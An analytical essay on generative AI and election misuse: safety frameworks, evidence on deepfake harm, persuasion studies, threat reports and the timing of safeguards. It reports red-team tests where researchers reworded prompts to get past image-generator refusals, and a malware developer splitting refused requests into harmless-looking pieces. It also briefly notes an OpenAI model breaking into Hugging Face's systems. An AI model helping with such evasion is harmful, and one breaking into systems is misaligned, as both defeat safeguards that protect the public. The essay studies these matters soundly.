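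Revising a framework after an incident is sensible, since a company that never changed its thresholds would soon be testing for the wrong things. But the same company sets the threshold, runs the test, judges the result and can rewrite the rule. A review of Google DeepMind's latest framework, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed its new lower thresholds but found that it still relied on internal judgment with limited accountability to outsiders. All three companies also reserve some freedom to take competitors' actions into account.

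Laws have begun to limit this freedom, and they have put election manipulation back on OpenAI's list. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets its obligations under California law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The document sets a much lower threshold for systemic risk than the Preparedness Framework does, including any single incident that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. It also lists harmful manipulation as one of four risk categories and gives election interference as an example.

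OpenAI sets out three tiers of increasing danger for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may address the risk better than testing beforehand. The law has made OpenAI name the risk, but the company still has not said how capable of manipulation a model would have to be before it held back a release.

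## The case that fears of election misuse were exaggerated

Capability thresholds leave out election fakes because developers doubt that such fakes can cause severe harm. Some researchers doubt that these fakes have done much harm of any kind. Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue this in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay about the 2024 elections. If they are right, a filter in an image generator addresses a small part of the misinformation problem, and it matters less whether developers add it at launch or a year later.

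### Demand and distribution

Kapoor and Narayanan call distribution the main bottleneck for influence operations. Generative AI has cut the cost of making a false story to almost nothing, but it has not made it any easier to reach an audience. A partisan with 200 followers who posts a fake ballot photograph starts with 200 potential viewers, whether the picture cost him nothing or $300.

Their second point is about demand. People look for information that fits what they already believe, and they check it less carefully when they find it. Misinformation therefore does best among people who agree with its message and rarely convinces anyone else, however good the fake is. Extra fakes mostly compete for the attention of a small group of partisans who already consume a lot of them. This would explain why crude material works so well, such as video game footage and clips of unrelated events passed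 off as news. The security expert Bruce Schneier agrees in *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election* and adds that people share political material as "a form of social signaling". People who share a picture to show which side they are on may not care much whether it is real.

On this view, a filter on the image generator would not change people's minds about whether a vote was rigged, because they judge images by what they already believe. People who trust the count would doubt even a flawless fake, and those who are sure of fraud don't need one, since they would accept an old photograph of a drop box with a false caption.

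Kapoor and Narayanan think the claim applies best to close races in polarised countries, where the main parties are about equally able to reach voters and partisans already have all the misinformation they want. That description fits a US presidential election better than a county primary, where many voters know nothing about the candidates and have no fixed view.

### The 78 deepfakes

To test their argument, Kapoor and Narayanan checked whether anyone had meant to deceive in each of the 78 cases in the WIRED AI Elections Project, the magazine's database of known uses of AI in 2024 elections worldwide. They counted a fabricated speech by a candidate as deceptive, but not parody, an openly translated speech or a chatbot's error.

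Half of the cases, 39, involved no deceptive intent. The largest group of these came from campaigning, where 19 of 22 uses seemed meant to improve a campaign's materials. A Californian candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of his own voice to speak to voters. (The essay first claimed that most uses were not deceptive, and its authors later corrected this to half. Four of the deceptive cases were financial scams, which leaves 35 deceptive cases among 74 political ones.)

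They then estimated what the content in each of the 39 deceptive cases would have cost to make without AI, using photo editors, video editors or voice actors. No estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. When Donald Trump shared pictures suggesting that Taylor Swift and her fans supported him, some were AI-generated, but two showed a real fan at a real rally. A campaign could have produced more pictures like those two by handing out free T-shirts. One video that WIRED's database listed as AI-generated was the work of a hired actor.

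The estimates show that someone could have made these fakes without AI, but not that the same people would have. A campaign can easily afford a few hundred dollars, but a partisan with a phone who wants one picture tonight will not hire a photo editor. The estimates are also per item. At $300 each, a thousand different fakes would cost $300,000, so AI saves a lot of money for an operation that depends on volume. Whether the volume helps the operation depends on the argument about distribution.

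The database is also limited to cases that somebody noticed. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the low total could mean either that deepfakes were a smaller problem than people had feared or that many entries are missing. They point out that another list, by the German Marshall Fund, has 133 entries, although it starts in September 2023. The agreement between the two lists is somewhat reassuring about widely seen fakes, which journalists tend to find. It is much less reassuring about pictures shared in private groups, which both lists would probably miss.

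### Other counts from 2024

Fact-checkers' records from that year also suggest that AI played a minor role. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the News Literacy Project, which documented false claims about the US election and found "cheap fakes", made with ordinary editing or a misleading caption, seven times as often as AI-generated content. An Indian fact-checker reviewed roughly ten times as many cheap fakes and conventional edits as deepfakes. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to 1.

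A ratio of seven to one puts a ceiling on what safeguards in AI tools could have achieved. If AI accounted for one fake in eight, then even perfect safeguards on every tool would have removed at most 12.5% of the total. Suppose instead that filters stopped 90% of attempts and that half of the people they stopped made a cheap fake instead. The total would have fallen by about 6%. (The last two figures are invented, and the calculation treats every fake as equally harmful.)

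Meta reported an even lower figure. Nick Clegg, then the company's president of global affairs, wrote in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024’s Global Elections* that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated on its services during major elections. Meta had an interest in reporting a low figure, and fact-checkers rate only a small selection of posts, but the result is consistent with the others.

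In PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, Schneier said that AI did not drive the spread of two major falsehoods in the final weeks of the US campaign: the claim that immigrants were eating pets and the rumours about federal relief after Hurricanes Milton and Helene.

Covert operations mostly failed to find an audience, which fits the argument about distribution. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (October 2024) reported that the company had disrupted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks that year and had seen no evidence that its models had helped any of them make a breakthrough in building viral audiences. The report covers only operations that OpenAI caught, but an operation that spread widely might also be easier to catch, so the sample may be less skewed toward failures than it first appears.

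Daniel Schiff of Purdue University, who studied the deepfakes of 2024, did see harm in them. He told PolitiFact that people had used them "seemingly quite effectively" to "stir partisan animus" and to fix misleading views of candidates in voters' minds. This is compatible with what Kapoor and Narayanan found about demand, because a fake that reaches only people who already agree with it will change few votes but can make those people angrier. That anger can still do harm, for example when it leads people to threaten election workers.

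### Experiments on persuasion

The claim that outsiders are very hard to convince looks weaker for chatbots than for pictures. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues asked more than 2,300 Americans about their preferences before the 2024 presidential election. They randomly assigned each person to talk with a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris or one arguing for Donald Trump, then asked again. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, a larger effect than researchers usually measure for television advertisements. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. In similar experiments with more than 3,600 people in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points.

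In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) report a much larger set of experiments, in which 76,977 people in Britain discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and better instructions did so by up to 27%. Tailoring the arguments to the individual mattered less. The models persuaded mainly by supplying a lot of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate.

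These are real effects on people who disagreed, and they came from argument, which a fake photograph doesn't offer. But the researchers paid people to give several minutes of attention, which is what campaigns find hardest to get. In a campaign, a voter can close the window, and will probably hear the other side's reply before election day. Also, most people who move a few points on a scale, say from 10 to 14, still vote the same way.

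The number of votes changed is roughly

votes changed = voters × share who have the conversation × share of those who switch

Suppose that in a state with 5 million voters, 1% have a long conversation with a campaign's chatbot and one in 50 of them changes sides. That makes 1,000 votes, enough to decide only a very close race. The experiments help estimate how many people change sides after such a conversation, but no laboratory study can measure how many voters will have one. That number could grow, since millions of people already ask chatbots about politics without any campaign paying for their attention. However, an outside manipulator can't easily change what those chatbots tell everyone else, so the developers are best placed to exploit that audience.

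### Campaign advertisements in 2026

American campaigns barely used AI-generated advertising in 2024. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political ads, found less than $50,000 of spending on it in that cycle, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. For the 2026 midterms, the group had identified 33 AI-generated ads and about $20 million of spending by May, then 220 videos and more than $137 million by October 11. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, puts final spending at more than 3,000 times the 2024 level and reports that 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups.

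The 2024 elections were therefore a very poor guide to how much campaigns would use AI. But these sums were spent on promotion, which tends to support Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about distribution. AI may have made the videos cheap to produce, but the sponsors still paid $187 million to show them to voters.

More than 70% of the videos in the October count carried no notice that they contained AI. The true share may well be higher, because the search method made labelled advertisements easier to find. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that its staff found advertisements partly by searching for AI disclaimers. Staff also relied on news reports and their own viewing, and they warn that the count is too low because it's often impossible to know whether an advertisement used AI. No federal rule requires a disclaimer, and Franz and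 Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame a patchwork of state laws for the missing labels.

An advertisement can lack a label without deceiving anybody. Some of these videos used AI only for stock footage, such as a handshake. Others went much further. Rogelberg describes an advertisement by Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, in which a synthetic version of his opponent, James Talarico, wrote in a Bible with a crayon and delivered an invented monologue on God and gender. Few viewers probably believed the crayon scene was real. The monologue is more troubling, because a viewer may know that the video is artificial and still assume that Talarico holds those opinions. Outside groups also ran misleading AI advertisements. Tuquero (2026), in *How James Talarico’s opponents use AI to boost false claims*, found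 that a conservative nonprofit's advertisements had skewed his words and positions.

Talarico won, and Javaid (2026) cited the Republicans' heavy midterm losses in concluding that *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. Republican strategists told her that campaigns were still learning how to use the technology. *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, an article on the polling site FiftyPlusOne, had already pointed to growing evidence that such ads can backfire.

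The result rules out a very large effect in the sponsors' favour but not a small one, because nobody knows how Talarico would have done without the deepfakes. If they cost him half a percentage point, ordinary polling error would hide it. Comparing similar voters who did and did not happen to see the advertisements would give a better estimate, but that takes longer than the few weeks since the election.

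Votes are also only one measure of harm. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that candidates may spend more time correcting falsehoods and less explaining their plans, and that some voters may decide to believe nothing at all. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reported the same worry among experts in September, though neither Ridout nor those experts offered a measurement of it.

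### Covert deception in 2026

Paxton put his name on his advertisement, so anyone who objected knew whom to blame. The evidence about campaign advertising may not apply to covert deception, which hides its source.

*Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that influencers, political consultants and other creators tend to make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote their own side, because they want to avoid legal trouble and damage to their reputations. The paper contrasts this explanation with Kapoor and Narayanan's emphasis on cost and distribution, although it also argues that social context limits which content spreads. If fear of the consequences is what restrains campaigns, it will do little to restrain an anonymous account or a foreign intelligence service, so safeguards in the tool matter more for those users.

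The Iranian operation that OpenAI reported in October also shows a way around the distribution problem. Its invented reporters offered their articles to small and medium-sized news outlets that already had readers, so they did not need their own followers. Ahmed reports that Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said the work "looked and felt and read authentic" enough for legitimate outlets to publish it. Here fluent, easily produced writing helped the operation get distribution, so the difficulty of distributing articles was not independent of the difficulty of writing them. But the figure of almost 100 articles measures output, and it is unknown how many people read or believed them.

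It is also unclear whether the fake picture of a Californian at a ballot box changed anyone's mind, even though it reached enough people for PolitiFact to investigate it. Public evidence from 2026 includes many attempts at covert deception but almost nothing about their effects. This lack of evidence should not be treated as a finding of no harm.

### Whether little measured harm means little need for safeguards

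One reply to Kapoor and Narayanan is that 2024 went well because the safeguards worked. *How OpenAI is approaching 2024 worldwide elections* estimates that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the main US candidates in the month before the vote. Most of the people asking were presumably not forgers, and some will have gone to another tool, so the refusals prevented far fewer deceptions than that, though possibly more than the few dozen in WIRED's database.

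For fake evidence of voter fraud, though, this reply is weak. The Center for Countering Digital Hate had shown in March 2024 that popular generators often produced such scenes on request. If filters had been the main thing preventing a flood of fake ballot photographs, that gap should have let one through, and the records for 2024 show nothing of the kind. Low demand for new fakes, or the ease of making them without AI, explains this better. (It remains possible that few forgers knew about the gap.)

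A more convincing reply is that the deepfake counts leave out much of what critics fear. Kapoor and Narayanan set aside some of these harms themselves, though they call both sexual images made without consent and the "liar's dividend" real dangers. The liar's dividend, which lets a politician dismiss a genuine recording as a fake, is an election harm that a list of deepfakes cannot capture because the recording is real. Such a list would also omit the hours that an election office spends answering a rumour.

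Models have improved since 2024, but Kapoor and Narayanan expected better technology to make little difference because it does not change what partisans want to believe. The midterms give no clear reason to doubt this for single pictures. Their case is less secure for abilities that were rare in 2024, such as agents that can run hundreds of accounts or chatbots that argue patiently with one voter at a time. They assume AI does not reduce the cost of distribution, but an agent that finds its own audience would. Evidence from 2024 cannot settle how well such an agent would work.

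The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) renewed the warnings a month before the midterms, but noted that 2024 was also "supposed to be the 'first AI election'". A developer reading both the warnings and the record could reasonably lower its estimate of the harm from a fake ballot photograph. In the negligence formula, a lower estimate makes P × L smaller, which reduces the burden that a precaution can justify. This weakens the case for delaying a whole product by months much more than the case for a narrow, low-burden filter on realistic scenes of ballot fraud.

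## How well forecasts of misuse have matched what happened

How much a developer should do before launch depends partly on how well anyone can predict misuse. People who favor learning from use assume that forecasts miss a lot of misuse, while their critics assume that the forecasts were good enough to act on. Capability thresholds help only if developers measure the right abilities. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, forecasts of election harm were too high.

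Large developers have generally been good at predicting the kinds of misuse that would occur, such as fraud. Their record is mixed on the form the misuse would take and poor on its volume and dates.

### What OpenAI expected from GPT-3

In March 2022, nearly two years after opening GPT-3 to outside developers, OpenAI compared the misuse it found with what it had feared. It had designed its first rules and detection tools for risks raised in research, such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, a related model that writes computer code. By 2022 it had stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing GPT-3, and their aims went far beyond political disinformation. Some were writing spam for dubious medical products, and others were role-playing racist fantasies.

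OpenAI said it had failed to anticipate some of this misuse and had underestimated how much of the rest there would be. It had probably anticipated the medical spam, because it had already listed mass-produced spam as a concern about GPT-2. If so, OpenAI foresaw this kind of misuse but underestimated its volume, which a company needs to know to decide which filter to build first.

OpenAI published no counts, and counts would have been hard to interpret because a company finds more of what it looks for. For example, if its tools caught half of all political misuse but only a tenth of all medical spam, and staff found 100 cases of each, the true numbers would be 200 and 1,000. This bias strengthens OpenAI's conclusion, because tools designed for political content and malware still detected a lot of other misuse, which was probably even more common than it looked.

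### The limit on long texts

One of OpenAI's early safeguards was based on a reasonable forecast but turned out to be the wrong defence. In past influence operations, people had written long misleading articles by hand. GPT-3 could write such articles for them, so OpenAI limited the length of the model's output.

OpenAI then ran a pilot study of longer texts and found that the length limit had little effect on how often people broke its rules. It came to think that short posts could be the greater risk, because people could use them to spread misleading content or make it look popular. An operator who wants 300 ten-word comments needs only 3,000 words in total and can generate them through many short requests, so a cap on length doesn't prevent this. Limiting the number of requests or monitoring accounts might.

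The pilot is weak evidence about propagandists, since few covert operations would have volunteered for it. But operations that OpenAI caught later support the revised forecast. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes how accounts connected to a marketing company in the Philippines generated thousands of comments, usually ten words or fewer, that praised President Marcos or criticised his vice-president. Another network, probably Chinese, generated 220 comments for a TikTok video that falsely accused a Pakistani activist of appearing in a pornographic film. TikTok displayed 199 comments under the video, so most of the apparent public reaction probably came from ChatGPT. A year later, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described accounts, also probably Chinese, that generated comments and images blaming AI data centres for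 higher electricity prices.

OpenAI had predicted the form of this misuse, but the comments had little effect. Most of the Philippine comments it found online drew no replies, likes or shares, and the rest drew only single-digit numbers.

Long articles also reappeared. The Iranian operation with the invented reporters was planting articles in news outlets, which is close to what OpenAI had originally feared, so that fear had some basis but was several years early. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, the same operation also posted comments in bulk.

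### Google DeepMind's study of reported misuse

OpenAI could describe only the misuse of its own products, but *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a study by Google DeepMind and other parts of Google, covered reports about many companies' tools. The team gathered reports published between January 2023 and March 2024, using software that scans social media, blogs and news sites, along with its own keyword searches. After removing duplicates and irrelevant reports, the team had 191 cases. Two researchers read each report separately and labelled the tactics in it. Where the report gave enough detail, the team also recorded who was involved and what they wanted.

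| Goal | Share | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping public opinion | 27% | Fake recordings of politicians, invented supporters, emotive images of war or urban decay |
| Profit | 21% | Mass-produced articles and books, paid services that "undress" people in photographs |
| Scams and fraud | 18% | Fake celebrity investment advertisements, cloned voices of relatives or colleagues |
| Research | 15% | Demonstrations of attacks on AI systems |
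| Harassment | 6% | Sexual images of women and girls made without consent |
| Reaching a wider audience | 4% | Recreated voices of dead people, used in campaigns |

Marchal and colleagues describe these figures as shares of cases, but in their table they divide by 249, the number of times they recorded a tactic being used in pursuit of a goal. A case that involved three tactics therefore counts three times.

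Political manipulation was the most common goal, so it was reasonable for OpenAI to prepare for it. But nearly three quarters of the 249 entries had other goals, and profit and fraud together accounted for more entries than political manipulation. A fake ballot photograph would count as falsified evidence meant to shape opinion, which describes 14 of the entries.

The people involved were less sophisticated than many forecasts had suggested. In nearly nine out of ten cases, they used a model's ordinary abilities rather than attacking the model itself, and most cases required little technical skill. Marchal and colleagues found only two attacks on AI systems that were not part of research. They also found new uses that were not openly malicious and broke no company's terms, such as political messages that did not disclose the use of AI. A developer that bases its list of likely misuses on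 its own usage policy will overlook harms the policy permits.

The study measures only reported misuse, and Marchal and colleagues warn that the press favours sensational incidents and that covert operations may go unreported. For example, the press usually covers a fake recording of a president but not a pensioner who loses $2,000 to a cloned voice. One fraud in the data did receive wide coverage, but it involved $25 million, which a finance worker sent to scammers after a video call with faked colleagues. The true share of fraud is therefore probably higher than 18%. Cyberattacks made up only about 1% of entries, perhaps because companies keep them quiet. Marchal and colleagues propose that companies pool anonymised reports of misuse, as the aviation industry does with safety incidents.

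### What developers write down

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) compared predictions with incidents more directly in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*. In July 2024, they collected about 461,000 model cards, which are developers' short descriptions of their models, from the sharing site Hugging Face. Only 14% had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections had nothing of substance, mostly because developers had left the template unchanged.

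The researchers compared the 37,401 risks that developers mentioned against 967 risks from academic and industry frameworks and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports.

| Type of harm | Developers' mentions | Researchers' lists | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
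| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Developers wrote mostly about bias and technical limits, which they can see while building a model. Rao and colleagues think developers overlook misuse because it depends on unpredictable human behaviour. When developers do mention misuse, their descriptions can be too vague to help. In the model card for one video model, the developer listed the risk as "outputs realistic faces", which describes an ability but not who might misuse it or who might be harmed.

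The gap is better evidence about ordinary developers than about OpenAI or Google, because many people on Hugging Face publish small models, and someone who shares a tool for sorting emails has no reason to mention deepfakes. The incident figures come from press reports, as do those in Google's study by Marchal and colleagues, but the two sources rank misuses differently. In the database, fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 15% of incidents, about twice the 7% for disinformation, surveillance and large-scale influence. In Google's study, political manipulation ranked above fraud. Part of the difference probably comes from how each team defined its categories, so neither ranking reliably shows which misuse is more common.

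### Threat reports from 2025 and 2026

Large developers now publish threat reports about the misuse they catch. By the October 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, OpenAI had reported more than 40 networks in 20 months. It repeatedly found the people behind them adding AI to work they already did, and it found no evidence that its models had given hackers new offensive abilities. After ChatGPT refused his direct requests, one Russian-speaking malware developer asked for innocent-looking pieces of code, which he probably assembled elsewhere.

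In the same report, OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others used it to commit them. Forecasts of misuse rarely consider this protective use. Counting only the scammers would overstate the net harm, although one successful scam can cost more than several correct warnings save.

Covert propaganda has also relied on human labour more than early warnings about automated writing suggested. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a fake research centre that Russian operatives ran in Latin America. The operatives used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents, among other things, but local recruits produced much of what the centre published. The recruits apparently did not know whom they were working for. Earlier, in August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from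 Russia* (2026) exposed a self-described expert community, supposedly based in Israel, that published copied academic work and a "sovereignty" index favourable to Russia. The campaign was elaborate but appears to have reached relatively few people.

Such reports can prove that a kind of misuse exists, but they are a poor guide to how common it is. Anthropic warned in September 2026 that its cases were the most notable and novel it had identified and "aren't typical misuse." Its report devoted 40 pages to influence operations and four to scams and fraud. Basu (2026) covered the report for Axios in *Anthropic report*, under a headline about war, spying and repression. A study based on press coverage would include only the cases that both the company and the journalists found interesting.

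### Cyberattacks in autumn 2026

Forecasts from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) are easier to check because they give dates and attach a fixed probability range to words such as "unlikely". In January 2024, the NCSC predicted that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years, mainly by improving existing methods. In May 2025, its *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* added that most attackers would use or adapt commercial and open-source models. The NCSC expected skilled criminals to get around the safeguards on AI models and security-testing tools, then sell the results as a service to novices. It also judged that fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027.

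On November 24, 2026, the agency reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, explains that attackers had combined software designed for testing an organisation's defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The weaknesses they exploited were not new, but the software worked faster and searched more thoroughly than a human attacker, and it cost little to run.

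The agency had therefore predicted both the kind and the form of these attacks. Its forecast of their volume deserves less credit, because "more" would have been correct whether attacks rose by 5% or 500%. Its judgment about automation looks weaker. The autumn attacks used known weaknesses, so they may not count as advanced, but an OpenAI model had already broken into Hugging Face's systems in July. That break-in suggests that the agency underestimated how quickly automation would improve, although it was not misuse and one case cannot refute a judgment of "unlikely".

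Warnings about timing became more precise as the rise approached. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, said of AI's effect on cyberattacks and defence that "the timeline is not years, it is months". In August OpenAI published an open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, signed by more than 100 organisations, including Anthropic and Google. Both warnings came early enough to be useful, though only by a few months.

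Officials may then have had trouble recognising that the rise had begun. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on November 3 that software companies were finding far more vulnerabilities, but that experts had not yet seen a matching increase in their exploitation. Three weeks later the agency dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. The experts and the agency may have been measuring different things. If they weren't, the agency was still predicting in November a rise that had begun two months earlier.

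### What the errors have in common

Developers have tended to focus more on dramatic misuse than on common misuse. OpenAI, for example, prepared for propaganda but encountered medical spam. This focus can be sensible. Suppose 10,000 spam victims lose $50 each, or $500,000 in total, while a model also creates a 1% chance of an attack that would cost $1 billion. The expected loss from the attack is $10 million, so preventing it deserves more of the budget. But a company would be wrong to conclude that the dramatic misuse will also be the most frequent, or to leave the spam without any safeguard because it seems dull.

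Forecasts also go wrong when they start from what a model can do and neglect who will want those abilities. GPT-3 could write long articles, so OpenAI limited them, but the Philippine marketing company needed to make a client's videos look popular. It also used ChatGPT to write sales pitches and statistics about its campaign. Anthropic describes a similar mismatch in cybersecurity, where many commentators concentrate on AI that writes attack code at scale. Anthropic thinks the danger is greater across the whole attack, because AI lets attackers work faster at every stage, against more targets and with fewer people. A good threat model would catch much of what a list of the model's abilities misses here.

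Misuse also depends on the product around a model. OpenAI acknowledged in 2022 that it had filtered toxic material from GPT-3's training data less aggressively than it might have because it first thought of the model as an internal research project, not a product. People misusing AI also combine products. In 2025 OpenAI banned a Russian operation that was using ChatGPT to write instructions apparently meant for other companies' video generators. Someone testing ChatGPT alone would have seen only harmless-looking text. Similarly, testing a model can show whether it will generate a fake ballot photograph, but the product determines whether the picture carries a label, how many versions one account can make and how easily the user can post them.

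The British agency avoided some of these errors by starting with what attackers already did and asking which steps AI would make easier or cheaper. Developers could do the same with scams and propaganda without access to an unreleased model. The method would be less reliable for an AI agent that could run a campaign in a way no human team has.

### Whether companies foresaw misuse and chose not to act

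Critics can offer the simpler explanation that companies forecast misuse well enough but decided that safeguards could wait. OpenAI had banned pictures of ballot boxes by July 2022, so it must have known that people might ask for them. Outsiders had also predicted the sexual deepfakes that people later made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. OpenAI has admitted that it was slower to deal with misuse where it lacked a clear policy, which fits either explanation. It may not have expected to need the policy, or it may have had other priorities.

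When a company has no safeguard against a misuse, outsiders cannot tell whether it neglected the problem or predicted the misuse correctly and judged the harm too small to justify a safeguard.

Internal records from before a launch would provide the best evidence. If staff gave a misuse a 5% chance of becoming common and it soon did, the forecast was probably at fault. If they put the chance at 80% and managers rejected the filter they proposed, the company chose to accept the risk. Outsiders rarely see such records, and negligence law gives companies a reason not to create them.

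The timing of a company's response is easier to observe. A company surprised by misuse should respond fairly soon after learning of it, while one that has decided to wait will still lack a safeguard long afterwards. OpenAI says it adapted its detection of GPT-3 misuse as new cases appeared, which is consistent with a forecasting error. By contrast, most of the image generators that Ahmed and Doyle tested still lacked a working safeguard against fake election evidence 31 months after the Center for Countering Digital Hate published its results. Developers might have launched the earliest generators without foreseeing this misuse, but that can't explain the launches that followed a public warning.

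Comparing companies also helps, because they all had access to the same published warnings. If one company can make its tool answer with cartoons and the others do not, they probably differ in priorities or technical skill rather than in what they knew. The comparison doesn't show whether the others judged the harm to be small or never seriously estimated it. A dated estimate from before each launch would settle that question.

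## Whether election safeguards were working when elections came

Governments set most election dates years ahead, so developers can rarely blame unexpected timing when an election safeguard is late. The United States holds congressional elections every second November, and most of the false stories that circulate beforehand are old ones. Election safeguards should therefore be the easiest to have ready on time.

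### Election plans and the voting calendar

| Event | Date | Time before the US general election |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI publishes its plan for the 2024 elections | January 15, 2024 | 42 weeks |
| Technology companies sign the Munich accord | February 16, 2024 | 38 weeks |
| X releases Grok's image generator | August 13, 2024 | 12 weeks |
| Meta publishes its plan for the 2026 midterms | February 2026 | About 9 months |
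| California's law on AI provenance data takes effect | August 2, 2026 | 13 weeks |
| OpenAI announces cartoons in place of realistic scenes of election interference | October 20, 2026 | 2 weeks |

Companies signed the accord in 2024, well before the US general election but after Bangladesh, Taiwan, Pakistan and Indonesia had voted and robocalls in a fake Biden voice had gone out in New Hampshire. The Hans India reported that OpenAI, Microsoft and Stability AI were among the 20 companies that signed. Midjourney was not in the initial group.

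The accord covered convincing fakes of candidates, election officials and other key figures, and false information about when, where and how to vote. A fake photograph of an anonymous person stuffing a ballot box is one of the most predictable election fakes, but it does not fit either description well.

Companies also announced plans early for 2026. In its February plan, Meta kept a special operations centre for elections and promised to label AI material it detects, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026). By June, OpenAI had published *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), promising reliable voting information, live results, provenance data and enforcement against people who interfere with elections.

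OpenAI announced the plan's most direct protection against fake ballot photographs in an update on October 20. It said it now turned requests for scenes of election interference, or scenes that might discourage voting, into cartoon-style illustrations. By then, some US states had been accepting votes for about a month. Brazil, the other country for which OpenAI had promised live results, had held the first round of its election on October 4 and was five days from the second.

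OpenAI did not say when it switched the measure on, so it may have been working before the announcement. If it began on October 20, the safeguard delay for ChatGPT Images 2.5 was six weeks, counting from the September 8 date on its system card. That is short for this field, but voting started during the delay.

### The image tests of March 2024

The month after companies signed the accord, the Center for Countering Digital Hate published its test of four image generators. Its 40 prompts were split evenly between pictures of Biden or Trump in compromising situations and scenes of election fraud or voter intimidation. Researchers began with a plain request, then tried to get around any safeguard. They counted a safeguard failure if the picture matched the request and at least two of three reviewers found it both realistic and misleading.

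| Tool | Candidates (20 prompts) | Voting (20 prompts) | All 40 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Microsoft Image Creator | 0% | 75% | 38% |
| DreamStudio (Stability AI) | 30% | 40% | 35% |
| ChatGPT Plus | 0% | 55% | 28% |
| All four | 24% | 59% | 41% |

In tests, Microsoft's and OpenAI's image generators refused every request for pictures of candidates but not every request for voting scenes, even though OpenAI's rules had banned pictures of ballot boxes since 2022.

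ChatGPT Plus did better against casual users than its 28% failure rate suggests. It was the only tool that produced no realistic picture from a plain request, so all 11 of its failures came after the researchers reworded the request. It would probably have stopped a partisan who gave up at the first refusal, but it would not have stopped one who spent a few more minutes trying other wordings.

DreamStudio's 35% failure rate is less reassuring, because the tool rarely refused anything. The rate was low mainly because many of its pictures contained obvious errors, and it would have risen if Stability AI had improved the model without changing the rules.

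Part of the gap between Midjourney's score and that of a tool that returns one picture may come from the number of pictures rather than from weaker safeguards. Midjourney normally returned four pictures per request, and the researchers counted a failure if any one of them was convincing. If each picture independently had a 23% chance of being convincing, a set of four would include at least one convincing picture about 65% of the time. Counting this way is reasonable as a measure of risk, because a forger needs only one good picture.

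The three companies that had signed the accord failed in 40 of 120 tests, or 33%, about half of Midjourney's rate. The accord can't explain much of this difference, because it was only weeks old and OpenAI had already promised in January to decline requests for pictures of candidates. Midjourney's founder, David Holz, told CNN that changes for the US election were "coming soon". The company was considering a 12-month ban on political pictures of Biden and Trump. The ban would have covered the candidate prompts, which accounted for half of Midjourney's failures, but not the prompts for voting scenes.

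### Voice cloning and a late launch

The Center tested six voice-cloning tools that spring, using the voices of well-known American and European politicians. The tools produced convincing clones in 80% of 240 tests, failing about twice as often as the image generators. The Center published the results at the end of May, four months after the New Hampshire robocalls and a week before voting began for the European Parliament. Developers of voice tools had therefore already seen a public example of this misuse and knew when the election would take place.

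X then launched an image generator, available through the Grok chatbot, twelve weeks before the US vote. X had signed the Munich accord, but the tool had few limits. Brewster and Rubinson (2024), in *Grok AI’s New Image Generator Is a Willing Misinformation Superspreader*, tested it within a week of its launch for NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. They found it at least 35% more likely than Midjourney or OpenAI's DALL-E to produce misleading pictures about major news topics when a malicious user asked for them.

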